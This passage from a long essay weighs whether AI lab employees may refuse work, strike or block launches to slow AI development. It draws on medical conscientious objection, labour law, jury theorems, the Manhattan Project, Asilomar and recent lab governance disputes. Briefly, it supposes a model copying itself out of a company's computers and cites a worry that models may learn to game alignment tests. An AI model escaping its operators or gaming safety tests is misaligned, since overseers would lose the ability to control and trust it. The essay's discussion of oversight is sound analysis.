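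Medicine has long dealt with this problem. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 lets clinicians refuse to take part in abortions on grounds of conscience, unless the treatment is necessary to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Under the usual professional rules, a doctor who objects must make sure that the patient can find another. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising staff involved in abortions. It held that the Act protected only hands-on participation, not delegating or supervising the work of others. The ruling took a narrower view of complicity than Kutz's and made it easier for hospitals to keep the service running.

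Italy has had more trouble, because well over half of its gynaecologists object to performing abortions. Their refusals are legal, but together they have made abortions hard to get in parts of the country. In a decision published in 2014, the European Committee of Social Rights found that Italy had violated women's right to health by failing to ensure access. The committee did not treat the individual doctors as wrongdoers.

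A mass refusal meant to stop a training run would deliberately break the condition that medicine places on conscientious refusal, since it works only if the company can't find anyone else to do the work. But the comparison is imperfect, because a patient is legally entitled to treatment and may need it within days, while nobody is entitled to a more capable AI model by a particular date. People who would have benefited from the model do lose something, but that doesn't entitle them to any particular engineer's labour.

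People have stronger claims on lab staff when it comes to models already in use. Businesses and hospitals rely on these models, and everyone relies on the staff who watch them for dangerous behaviour. If those staff walked out without warning, they would be more like a surgeon who leaves halfway through an operation. So by the medical analogy, staff have considerable freedom to jointly refuse to build the next model, but much less to abandon the current one.

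### The right to strike

Strikes already give workers an accepted way to refuse together. Unlike workers who resign en masse, strikers keep their claim to their jobs. *High Liberalism, Strikes, and Direct Action* discusses one account on which the right to strike combines individuals' rights to associate with one another. On this account, if each engineer may refuse, all of them may refuse together.

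An act that is acceptable for one person is not always acceptable when people agree to do it together. Any shop may raise its prices, but competition law forbids shops from agreeing to raise them together, because the agreement gives them a power over customers that none had alone. Workers who combine also gain such a power over their employer. The traditional justification for allowing this is that a single worker is weak. An employer can easily replace one person who complains about unsafe machinery, but has to negotiate with the whole factory.

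Gourevitch (2018), in *The Right to Strike*, develops a more radical version. He argues that the worst-off workers have little chance of winning without coercive tactics such as mass pickets and workplace occupations, since their employer can otherwise hire replacements. But these tactics violate other people's liberties of contract, association and property. For Gourevitch, the right to strike is a right to resist oppression, and the legal protection of those same liberties helps produce the oppression. He concludes that the right to strike takes priority over them, and that workers may use some coercive tactics and even break some laws.

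Gourevitch gives a reason why a group may impose burdens on other people without their consent, which the appeal to conscience does not. But he is defending people who resist a wrong done to themselves, while an engineer who strikes over the pace of AI is mainly worried about a wrong done to the world.

### Why political strikes are harder to defend

Workers who strike over pay and conditions are the people most affected, so they have an obvious claim to a say, and their employer can usually grant what they ask. Workers who strike for political aims may be no more affected than anyone else, and may be punishing their employer for something only a government can change. Critics also object that political strikers use market power to bypass democracy.

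American law reflects this distinction. Bunk's *Revaluing the Strike* explains that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 justified union activity as a way to settle disputes over wages, hours and working conditions. Reddy (2021), in *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike*, points out that the First Amendment protects political expression above all, whereas strike law favours economic aims over political ones. She describes Minneapolis bus drivers who refused to carry arrested protesters to jail after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The drivers said they did not want their labour to help shut down calls for justice. The president of their national union defended them on the legally safer ground that workers may refuse dangerous work during a pandemic.

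Reddy thinks the law partly invented the line between economic and political strikes. A century ago, strikes over factory work raised the question of whether democracy could survive in industrial America, and they helped bring about the labour laws of the 1930s. The legal scholar Noah Zatz recalls that when professional basketball players refused to play in August 2020 after a police shooting in Wisconsin, many commentators would not call it a strike because its aims were political.

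A strike over the pace of AI would have features of both kinds. It would concern the employees' own work, and they would be asking for something their employer could grant, since a lab can delay its own training run. But their reason for asking would be the effect on everyone else. Their claim would grow weaker as the demand grew broader. If they refused to train a model until someone had tested the safeguards, the demand would still be about their own work. If they refused to work until every lab in the world stopped, they would be punishing one company for decisions it doesn't control.

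The London union drive may test where this line falls. British law protects strikes only in disputes between workers and their own employer that mainly concern matters such as pay, conditions and the allocation of duties. A demand for the right to refuse certain projects fits that description better than a demand to end military contracts. The union campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini, according to Nolan. When the Communication Workers Union asked its members at DeepMind, 98 percent backed the bid for recognition, but the staff as a whole had not voted. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on November 12 the union and its partner, Unite, asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google DeepMind replied that it respected employees'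 right to choose and had acted in good faith. By December 1 a vote covering about 1,200 people was approaching, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

### Can well-paid engineers be oppressed?

Gourevitch has badly off workers in mind, and writes elsewhere of low-wage workers who lose billions of dollars a year to wage theft and of employers who use illegal tricks to break unions. Tech workers are well paid, as IPS Journal observes, and many AI engineers could find another excellent job within weeks. Calling them oppressed seems absurd, and if they can leave so easily, they hardly need a right to stop work and keep their jobs.

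The best reply starts from a different basis for the right to strike. *The Right to Strike and Contestatory Citizenship* (Estlund and Bogg, 2018) grounds it in the republican ideal of non-domination, or freedom from another's unchecked power, and in citizens' ability to contest decisions. A high salary provides neither. Google's researchers were well paid when the company negotiated its Pentagon deal, but one told Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about it after Google had signed. Resigning would not have given them a say or taken back the work they had already put into Gemini, and they would have lost whatever influence they had over its use.

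Well-paid engineers also have less need of the tactics that require Gourevitch's stronger justification. Poultry workers may have to blockade a plant to keep replacements out, whereas a few hundred specialists can stay at home. But Gourevitch defines coercion as leaving someone with no reasonable alternative and letting them know it. A group that no one can replace may be able to do this without picketing, as OpenAI's staff did to their board in 2023.

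This reply therefore gives lab employees an ordinary right to strike, but not the wider licence that Gourevitch gives to the oppressed. The more completely a strike removes everyone else's choices, the less the employees' own situation can justify it. They would have to rely on the danger to the public, and then explain why the public should not make the decision.

### What conscience permits

Employees can easily justify speaking out on grounds of conscience, and those who have helped create a danger have a particular reason to warn people about it. Publishing confidential material needs more care because it can harm colleagues or help rivals build the technology these employees fear.

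The four-step argument is enough to justify resignation. It applies whether someone leaves publicly, as Jacob Coxon did, or under a cover story, as Rotblat did. It also applies to people who resign on the same day, provided they are really leaving and not bargaining, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023.

When employees collectively refuse work, conscience justifies each person's refusal, and the right to strike justifies acting together and making demands of their employer. They should keep existing systems safe, ask for something the company can grant, and let willing colleagues continue. Within those limits, they can slow their own company without asking the public first. Conscience does not give them the right to set the pace for everyone, even if they turn out to have the power to do so.

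The argument from conscience does not support blocking. Engineers who lock colleagues out of a computing cluster, or withhold the passwords needed for a launch, are controlling other people's work as well as their own. An engineer may refuse to press the launch button but must let someone else press it.

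## The case from knowledge: those who build the systems see the dangers first

Engineers have a right of conscience to refuse to work on a model they think is dangerous, even if they are wrong. Many lab employees could make a stronger claim. They work with these systems every day and know things about them that ministers and voters don't, so perhaps their judgement about the pace of development should count for more.

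Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, studied 25 collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020 and found that workers justified their demands for a say with three kinds of claim. Some said they suffered the harm themselves. Food delivery drivers in China have gone on strike dozens of times, partly over apps that told them to ride against the traffic to save time. Others claimed control over the product of their labour, as Microsoft employees did in 2018 when they asked the company not to bid for a Pentagon computing contract. Others appealed to their close knowledge of a system. In 1986, fourteen AT&T employees and thirty outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would be too error-prone to run responsibly. They argued that such a large program would inevitably contain bugs and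 that nobody could test it fully.

Lab staff who fear a catastrophe have a weak case for a special say over the pace of AI development if they argue that they would suffer the harm, because everyone else would suffer it too. Their labour, like their conscience, gives them a say over their own contribution, but hundreds of colleagues also built the model, and millions of strangers wrote the text it learned from. Their close knowledge of the systems is a more promising basis because outsiders lack it.

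### What insiders can see

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

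Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. For example, METR could not publish its estimates of progress in algorithms or the details of what might hold further progress back. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The remaining evidence was mainly an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR added other companies' models to the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4.

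Access to internal data greatly changed what people believed. The unreleased models ruled out the view that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that view. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project or see the redacted evidence.

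Anthropic had also been more confident in public than in private. In its published risk report for August, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

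A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full METR assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4, though its head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. So some Anthropic employees knew more about the speed of AI progress than the elected politicians whose job was to examine it.

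Mowshowitz thinks outsiders had less excuse for their surprise. People inside the labs had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate that put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. He has a point, but their surprise also shows that a warning achieves little when listeners can't see the reasons for it, because they have to guess whether the speaker is well informed, frightened or promoting a product.

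### What insiders can miss

Employees don't all see the same things. A recruiter at a lab may know no more about its latest model than a careful newspaper reader. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also note that in some complex systems, no single person understands how all the parts interact.

Even researchers who use a model every day can misjudge it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of staff who had used the model. METR (2026) found the survey weak because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that well-calibrated answers of this kind are hard to get, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the company's conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

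In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools are much better now, and self-reports may have improved too. Anthropic staff now say informally that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, and Cotra, working backwards from METR's published results, estimated a speedup of roughly tenfold. Cotra calls that estimate very uncertain, but it suggests that the staff are not misjudging their speed as the programmers did.

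Familiarity can also make people stop noticing a danger. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The disaster is the classic case for listening to engineers, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how both engineers and managers working on the boosters had seen seal damage on earlier flights and gradually come to accept it as normal.

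Another difficulty for the argument from knowledge is that executives are insiders too. A lab's chief executive can ask to see any of the evidence METR saw. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that staff are still better placed because they are closest to the technology, have less ego at stake when they change their minds, and may spot flaws before their leaders do. The Challenger engineers fit that description. These are reasons for executives to listen to their staff, but they don't yet show that staff should overrule executives.

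### When a thousand judges are better than one

Any one engineer may misread the evidence, but it seems less likely that the more than one thousand who signed Pacing the Frontier would. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this kind of reasoning is sound, for a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if each member is right more often than not, and one member's error doesn't make another's more likely, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward certainty as the group grows.

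If 1,001 judges are each right 55 percent of the time, on average about 551 of them will be right, and chance will usually move that number up or down by about 16. The majority is wrong only if the number falls to 500 or lower, a drop of more than three times the usual variation, so the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right only 63 percent of the time.

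Now suppose that all 1,001 judges rely on the same test, which gives the right answer 55 percent of the time. They will all be right or all be wrong together, so the group is right only 55 percent of the time, no more often than a single judge.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyse the more realistic case in which people share evidence but sometimes misread it. Suppose the evidence points to the truth 70 percent of the time and each person reads it correctly 80 percent of the time. One person will be right 62 percent of the time, and a very large group will be right about 70 percent of the time. Adding people cancels the misreadings but does not correct for misleading evidence. Dietrich and List think many expert panels work like this.

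Most lab staff probably resemble such a panel, because colleagues at one company study the same models with the same tests and discuss the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment tests. If it has, a thousand researchers who trust those tests will all make the same mistake. A secret ballot would stop them from copying each other's votes, but they would still rely on the same bad tests.

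Comparing the views of staff at different labs helps a little, since each lab has its own models and internal data. But suppose five labs had independent evidence, and each lab's evidence supported the right conclusion 55 percent of the time. If everyone followed their own lab's evidence, a majority of the labs would be right only 59 percent of the time, however many people they employed. Real labs' evidence is less independent than this, because they use similar methods and researchers move between them. A petition is also a poor substitute for a vote, because it counts only the people who agree.

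Political theorists more often use Condorcet's theorem to defend democracy than to defend experts. A million independent voters who were each right 51 percent of the time would be even more reliable than the 1,001 engineers. Real voters are not independent either, since they follow the same news. But the public far outnumbers lab staff, so the staff have to base their claim on having seen better evidence rather than on their numbers.

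### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if lab staff do know best, this would not give them the right to decide. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that those people should be in charge. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know which operation a patient needs but has no right to perform it if the patient refuses. Estlund gives his fullest account in *Democratic Authority* (2008).

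In 2006, the economist Bryan Caplan and Estlund debated whether economists, who understand economic policy better than most people, should get more say over it. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists' expertise entitles them to more power, and that this was enough to defeat the proposal. According to Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he thought the question "What makes you boss?" could have a good answer, but not "because I know best." An expert's authority would have to rest on a claim to expertise that a wide range of reasonable people could accept.

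Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is still a far better reason than "because there are more of us". That reply is weaker against Estlund, whose defence of democracy doesn't rest on numbers alone. He argues that democracy tends to make better decisions than chance would, and does so in a way that people can accept without first agreeing on who the experts are. Lab staff would have trouble meeting that standard, because people disagree about which AI researchers to believe and the researchers disagree with one another.

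In Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund. Brennan argues that nobody should have to live under the decisions of ignorant or irrational people, so he doesn't need to show that experts are entitled to rule. This is a more serious challenge to a government that wants to set the pace of AI, because a minister who has never heard of automated AI research could do enormous damage. But the obvious remedy is to inform the minister, and replacing them with an engineer makes sense only if they can't or won't learn.

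Estlund's objection applies to staff who block a launch and, to some extent, to those who strike until their company changes course, but not to those who resign or publish a warning.

### How much risk is worth how much benefit?

The right pace of AI development depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of future AI systems and how much a delay would reduce that chance, which are technical questions. It also depends on a value judgment about how much risk is worth accepting for how much benefit, and for whom.

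Suppose everyone agreed on the technical estimates that delaying advanced AI by a year would lower the chance that it kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, but would also postpone medical advances that would have prevented 6 million deaths. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the lower risk would save about 8 million lives on average. On a simple count of lives, the delay would be slightly better.

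Someone with a fatal illness might still reasonably prefer the faster pace. A person who cares about future generations would say the count leaves out most of the people at stake, and would want a much longer delay. Others would say nobody may gamble with the lives of people who haven't agreed to it, whatever the average result. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make anyone better at choosing among these views. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help either, because it applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and people dispute whether this one does.

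The two parts are hard to separate completely. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A researcher who calls a model "safe enough to release" is both describing the model and judging what counts as enough. The technical part also requires knowledge from outside computer science. Whether an American delay would reduce the danger depends partly on what China's government would do, and engineers at AI labs have no special knowledge of that.

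### Advice without power: Chicago, 1945

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb had views on how it should be used. In June 1945 seven of them at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the US government not to drop it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. It predicted that a surprise attack would destroy the world's trust in America and set off an arms race, because other countries could build their own bombs within a few years.

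The committee said it did not presume to speak with authority on national or international policy. Its members felt obliged to speak, and claimed a hearing, because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of humanity.

The government also consulted four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. They could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised.

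In July, Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition to President Truman. The signers asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Groves, the head of the project, held it until August 1. Truman apparently never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

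The Chicago scientists turned out to be right about the arms race. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, and it tested one in 1949. But the scientists, who all worked at the same laboratory, disagreed about whether and how to use the American bomb, which physics couldn't settle. In a July 1945 poll of 150 of them, 15 percent wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective. 46 percent chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26 percent chose a demonstration in America with Japanese observers present, and 13 percent opposed any military use.

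Szilard accepted that the decision was Truman's. The decision-making process went wrong because the project's head controlled whether its critics reached the president, while secrecy rules kept them from telling the public. Anthropic's right to redact METR's findings is a much milder form of the same problem, since METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence.

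### Scientists pause their own work: Asilomar, 1975

Biologists went further in the 1970s. They had recently learned to splice DNA from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

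In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories, and some would require bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

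Many people who want AI researchers to slow down see Asilomar as a model. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing by the science and society scholars Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, criticises that view, arguing that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem before anyone else could. The scientists focused mainly on preventing laboratory accidents, on which they were the experts, and set aside biological weapons, the deliberate release of engineered organisms and the ethics of altering human beings. Later disputes over genetically modified crops suggest that many people cared about matters the meeting had left out. Jasanoff and her colleagues want the public to help choose the questions, not only comment on the experts' answers.

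The same criticism applies to AI. Pacing the Frontier is about the danger that automated AI research will advance faster than humans can control it. People who worry mainly about losing their jobs, or about a few companies gaining too much power, might have asked the government for quite different tools.

Asilomar's defenders reply that the organisers had only a few days and one urgent problem they knew how to address. The scientists paused their own experiments and left everyone else free to take up the remaining questions, and some did. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of local residents studied them. The city then let the work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones.

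That is a good defence of the pause but a less convincing one of the later rules, because the scientists' view of the risk shaped those rules from the beginning, and few towns had the means or the interest to start again as Cambridge did.

AI employees would also find Asilomar harder to copy than it looks. Most of the biologists worked at universities or public institutes, and few had a financial stake in the result, whereas company scientists already dominate frontier AI. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

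### What knowledge entitles employees to

Knowledge gives lab employees a strong claim to be heard. A politician can ignore most letters from the public without neglecting their duty, but someone about to decide how fast AI should develop would be neglecting their duty if they refused to listen to people with direct evidence of the danger. Employees also need a way to reach that person without going through their own managers, as Szilard's petition shows.

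The argument from knowledge also supports a duty to disclose, which falls first on the companies. Cotra argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge it for themselves. Those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less than lab employees from faster development. When a company withholds important evidence of danger, its staff have some duty to speak up, which is why the 2024 Right to Warn letter asked for protection for those who do.

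The duty has limits. Anthropic made its redactions because the information could speed up other developers, and an employee who wants AI to slow down should take that seriously. Leaking a better training method as evidence that progress is too fast would help other developers move faster. Staff can often describe a danger without revealing how to build the system that causes it. When they can't, they could tell a body that can keep the details confidential, the arrangement Byrne proposed to Anthropic.

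Knowledge does not give employees a general right to decide the pace of AI development. The decision depends partly on values, about which they have no special insight, and being right would not by itself give them authority over other people. The exception is an emergency. An engineer who sees a model copying itself out of the company's computers should cut the connection first and explain afterwards, since nobody else could learn of the danger in time to act. The engineer may act alone only until someone with the authority to decide can take over. A decision about the pace of AI usually takes months, which leaves time for engineers to tell others what they know.

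## The case for the public and its elected governments

The democratic view holds that the people who will live with the results of AI development should set its pace, even if engineers understand the danger best. Advanced AI could change how almost everyone works, learns and receives medical care, and how countries fight wars. Supporters of this view argue that people should therefore decide as equals how much risk to accept, by voting or by electing others to decide for them.

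Graduates of certain British universities could vote for a university member of Parliament as well as in the place where they lived, until Parliament abolished the practice in 1948. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed going further, with extra votes for professionals, employers and skilled workers. Few people would support either arrangement today. Yet lab employees who forced a slowdown on everyone would have a much greater advantage than either arrangement offered, because nobody outside the labs would have a vote at all.

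If air traffic controllers refused to land any plane until the legislature doubled the tax on jet fuel, even someone who wants that tax could object. The controllers would be using their place in the economy to win it, and that place gives them no better claim to set taxes than a nurse or a farmer has. Another group with similar power might want the tax abolished.

This objection allows that voters may choose badly, because they can then remove the people responsible and try something else. An elected government therefore does well on authorisation and accountability, at least towards its own citizens. Its officials have conflicts of interest of their own, such as wanting a military advantage or a rising stock market before an election. It also does worse on competence, although it can hire experts more easily than a group of experts can get a mandate.

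The objection also applies to executives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently said that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin wants any system for governing AI to be representative, transparent and accountable. A private bargain between executives and officials would fail that standard even if some of the officials were elected.

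### Market power as vigilantism

The philosopher Waheed Hussain developed this kind of objection into a theory of when people may use economic power to change society. His *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012) argues that consumers who use their buying power to force social change can act like vigilantes. Even if a vigilante beats up the right burglar, and the burglar deserves punishment, the vigilante has taken over a decision that belongs to courts acting under public rules. The paper is about shoppers, but its reasoning also fits workers who withhold their labour.

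Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, set out Hussain's reasoning before criticising it. Hussain imagines a rich person who bribes officials to spend more on health care for the poor. The policy may be an improvement, but the way it came about is objectionable. He also compares buying power with the vote. Society gives citizens the vote and limits how they may use it, for example by forbidding them to sell it. Society also creates and maintains markets, so it can reasonably ask how people use the power that markets give them.

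Hussain exempts people who shop only for price and quality, because markets need such shoppers to make people better off. He also exempts those who only want to avoid doing wrong themselves. His argument would therefore apply to an engineer who joins a mass refusal aimed at changing the company's course, but not to one who quits to avoid taking part in dangerous work.

According to Hussain, people who use their bargaining power to change society must meet six conditions:

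1. They deprive nobody of basic liberties.
2. They pursue a reasonable idea of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue.
4. They make their decisions in a suitably representative and deliberative way.
5. They produce standards and arguments on which lawmakers could base a law.
6. They try to make the public aware of the issue and, if necessary, to get it onto the legislature's agenda.

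### Could a refusal by lab staff meet his conditions?

If six hundred engineers refused to train their lab's next model until independent testers confirmed that the company could monitor it, they would take away nobody's basic liberties. Customers could still speak, worship and vote as they pleased, and nobody has a basic liberty to use a model that doesn't exist yet. The engineers would, however, violate their colleagues' basic liberties if they threatened those who wanted to keep working.

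They would probably meet the second condition too, because preventing a catastrophe is a reasonable aim even to people who think the danger is small. Engineers who refused in order to help a rival company they held shares in would not.

The third condition is harder to apply, because lawmakers can deal with an issue by deliberately leaving it alone. No American law sets the pace of AI development, though officials have intervened over particular models. If Congress had voted to let this lab go ahead, a refusal meant to reverse that vote would clearly break the condition.

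The engineers would have the most difficulty with the fourth. A strike ballot would make their decision representative of the staff, and a proper debate beforehand would make it deliberative. But a patient waiting for a new drug, or a farmer in Kenya, would have no part in it. The engineers could publish a draft of their demand, invite outside criticism and revise it in response. Hussain requires only that the process be "appropriately representative", which leaves room to argue about how much consultation is enough.

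To meet the fifth condition, they would have to make a demand specific enough for lawmakers to enact, which "slow down" is not. For example, they could demand that no company train a model above a stated level of capability before it passes a particular test. Lawmakers could make that a law for the whole industry.

The sixth condition rules out secrecy. Engineers who let deadlines slip and blamed software bugs might delay a model as much as strikers would, but the public would learn nothing. An open refusal, with published reasons and a proposed law, would meet the condition. Because the engineers may act only where the democratic process has not, they should presumably return to work, or quit, once a legislature has decided.

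### In defence of market vigilantes

MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, reply to Hussain by defending "market vigilantism", a label they accept. They treat market pressure as one of many ways to try to improve the world, along with political activism, volunteering and giving money. This comparison makes Hussain's conditions look demanding. A donor may give a fortune to a campaign without consulting a representative group of citizens, so it is fair to ask why a shopper who boycotts a company should have to.

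Hussain's conditions also seem to count against some widely admired campaigns. In 1935, Congress protected most American workers' right to organise but left out farm workers. Thirty years later, grape pickers in California went on strike, and millions of shoppers eventually boycotted grapes in support. Many growers signed union contracts in 1970. On a strict reading of the third condition, Congress had already dealt with the issue, so the shoppers should have lobbied for a new law instead of boycotting. A looser reading would permit the boycott, but it would also let lab employees keep up a refusal after a legislature had decided against them.

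The grape boycott is a weaker precedent for lab employees than they might hope. A consumer boycott usually needs wide public support to succeed, which makes it at least roughly representative, whereas a few hundred irreplaceable specialists can influence the pace of AI development without any public support.

Fink and Schubert make a different objection, that Hussain's conditions depend too much on motive. A shopper who violates other people's rights for the sake of a cause could escape the conditions by no longer caring about anyone else and buying whatever is cheapest. Yet ordinary shopping also transforms society, and Hussain himself says it has helped to produce new forms of work and even new cities.

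Applied to a lab, his theory would seem to have the strange result that engineers who stopped work to prevent a catastrophe would face all six democratic conditions, while engineers who stopped work to get a bigger bonus, or who sped AI up because the work paid well, would face none. Fink and Schubert's objection suggests that whatever conditions apply to employees who slow AI down should also apply to executives who speed it up, though it does not make it any more acceptable for a few people to impose their will on everyone else.

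### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI accepts in principle that it should not decide the pace of AI development by itself. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that democratic processes, and not only AI labs, should make the key decisions about AI. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applied this principle to pace. The company wrote that no single lab, company or "special interest group" should be left to make such decisions, and that democratic processes should make them with good information about what AI can do, how well safeguards work and what other countries are doing.

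Six days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. But OpenAI's proposals for the United States would give the government much less power. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. It could recommend changes, and companies would have to publish its findings and their responses, but it could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty.

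OpenAI also wanted the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, which would take decisions away from elected state legislatures. OpenAI had a practical reason for wanting to limit CAISI's powers at first, since a new institution needs expertise before it can use them well. Congress could later use CAISI's findings to set a pace, but until then each company would keep choosing its own.

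The timing of OpenAI's proposal shows how closely a company can involve itself in the democratic process meant to control it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI published the proposal a day after a White House executive order on AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

OpenAI didn't say whether its own employees would count as a special interest group. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) lists workers among the people who should shape AI's future, along with governments, researchers and the public. Workers can shape a decision with evidence and arguments without making it. But if OpenAI's engineers ever refused to train a model, the company could consistently argue only that neither it nor they had the right to set the pace.

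### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the claims of elected government in practice. Anthropic sold its Claude models for military use but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until the 27th to accept them, and the company refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

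The Trump administration said Anthropic was trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). This was a serious version of the democratic objection. Voters elect a president, who appoints a secretary to run the armed forces within limits set by Congress and the courts. If every supplier could add its own rules of war, a country's military policy would depend on who made its equipment. Officials who rely on a supplier also have reason to worry about what it will refuse next. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

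Anthropic could accept all of this and still say that a government's right to decide how it fights doesn't entitle it to any particular company's help. Its lawyer argued that officials who distrusted Claude could simply stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon went further, because its designation also applied to contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems.

Two courts then reached conflicting results. The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California blocked one of them, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The same court had blocked it provisionally in March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The government told the federal appeals court in Washington that the second designation was a separate action, so the California ruling did not help Anthropic there, as MLex's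 *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports.

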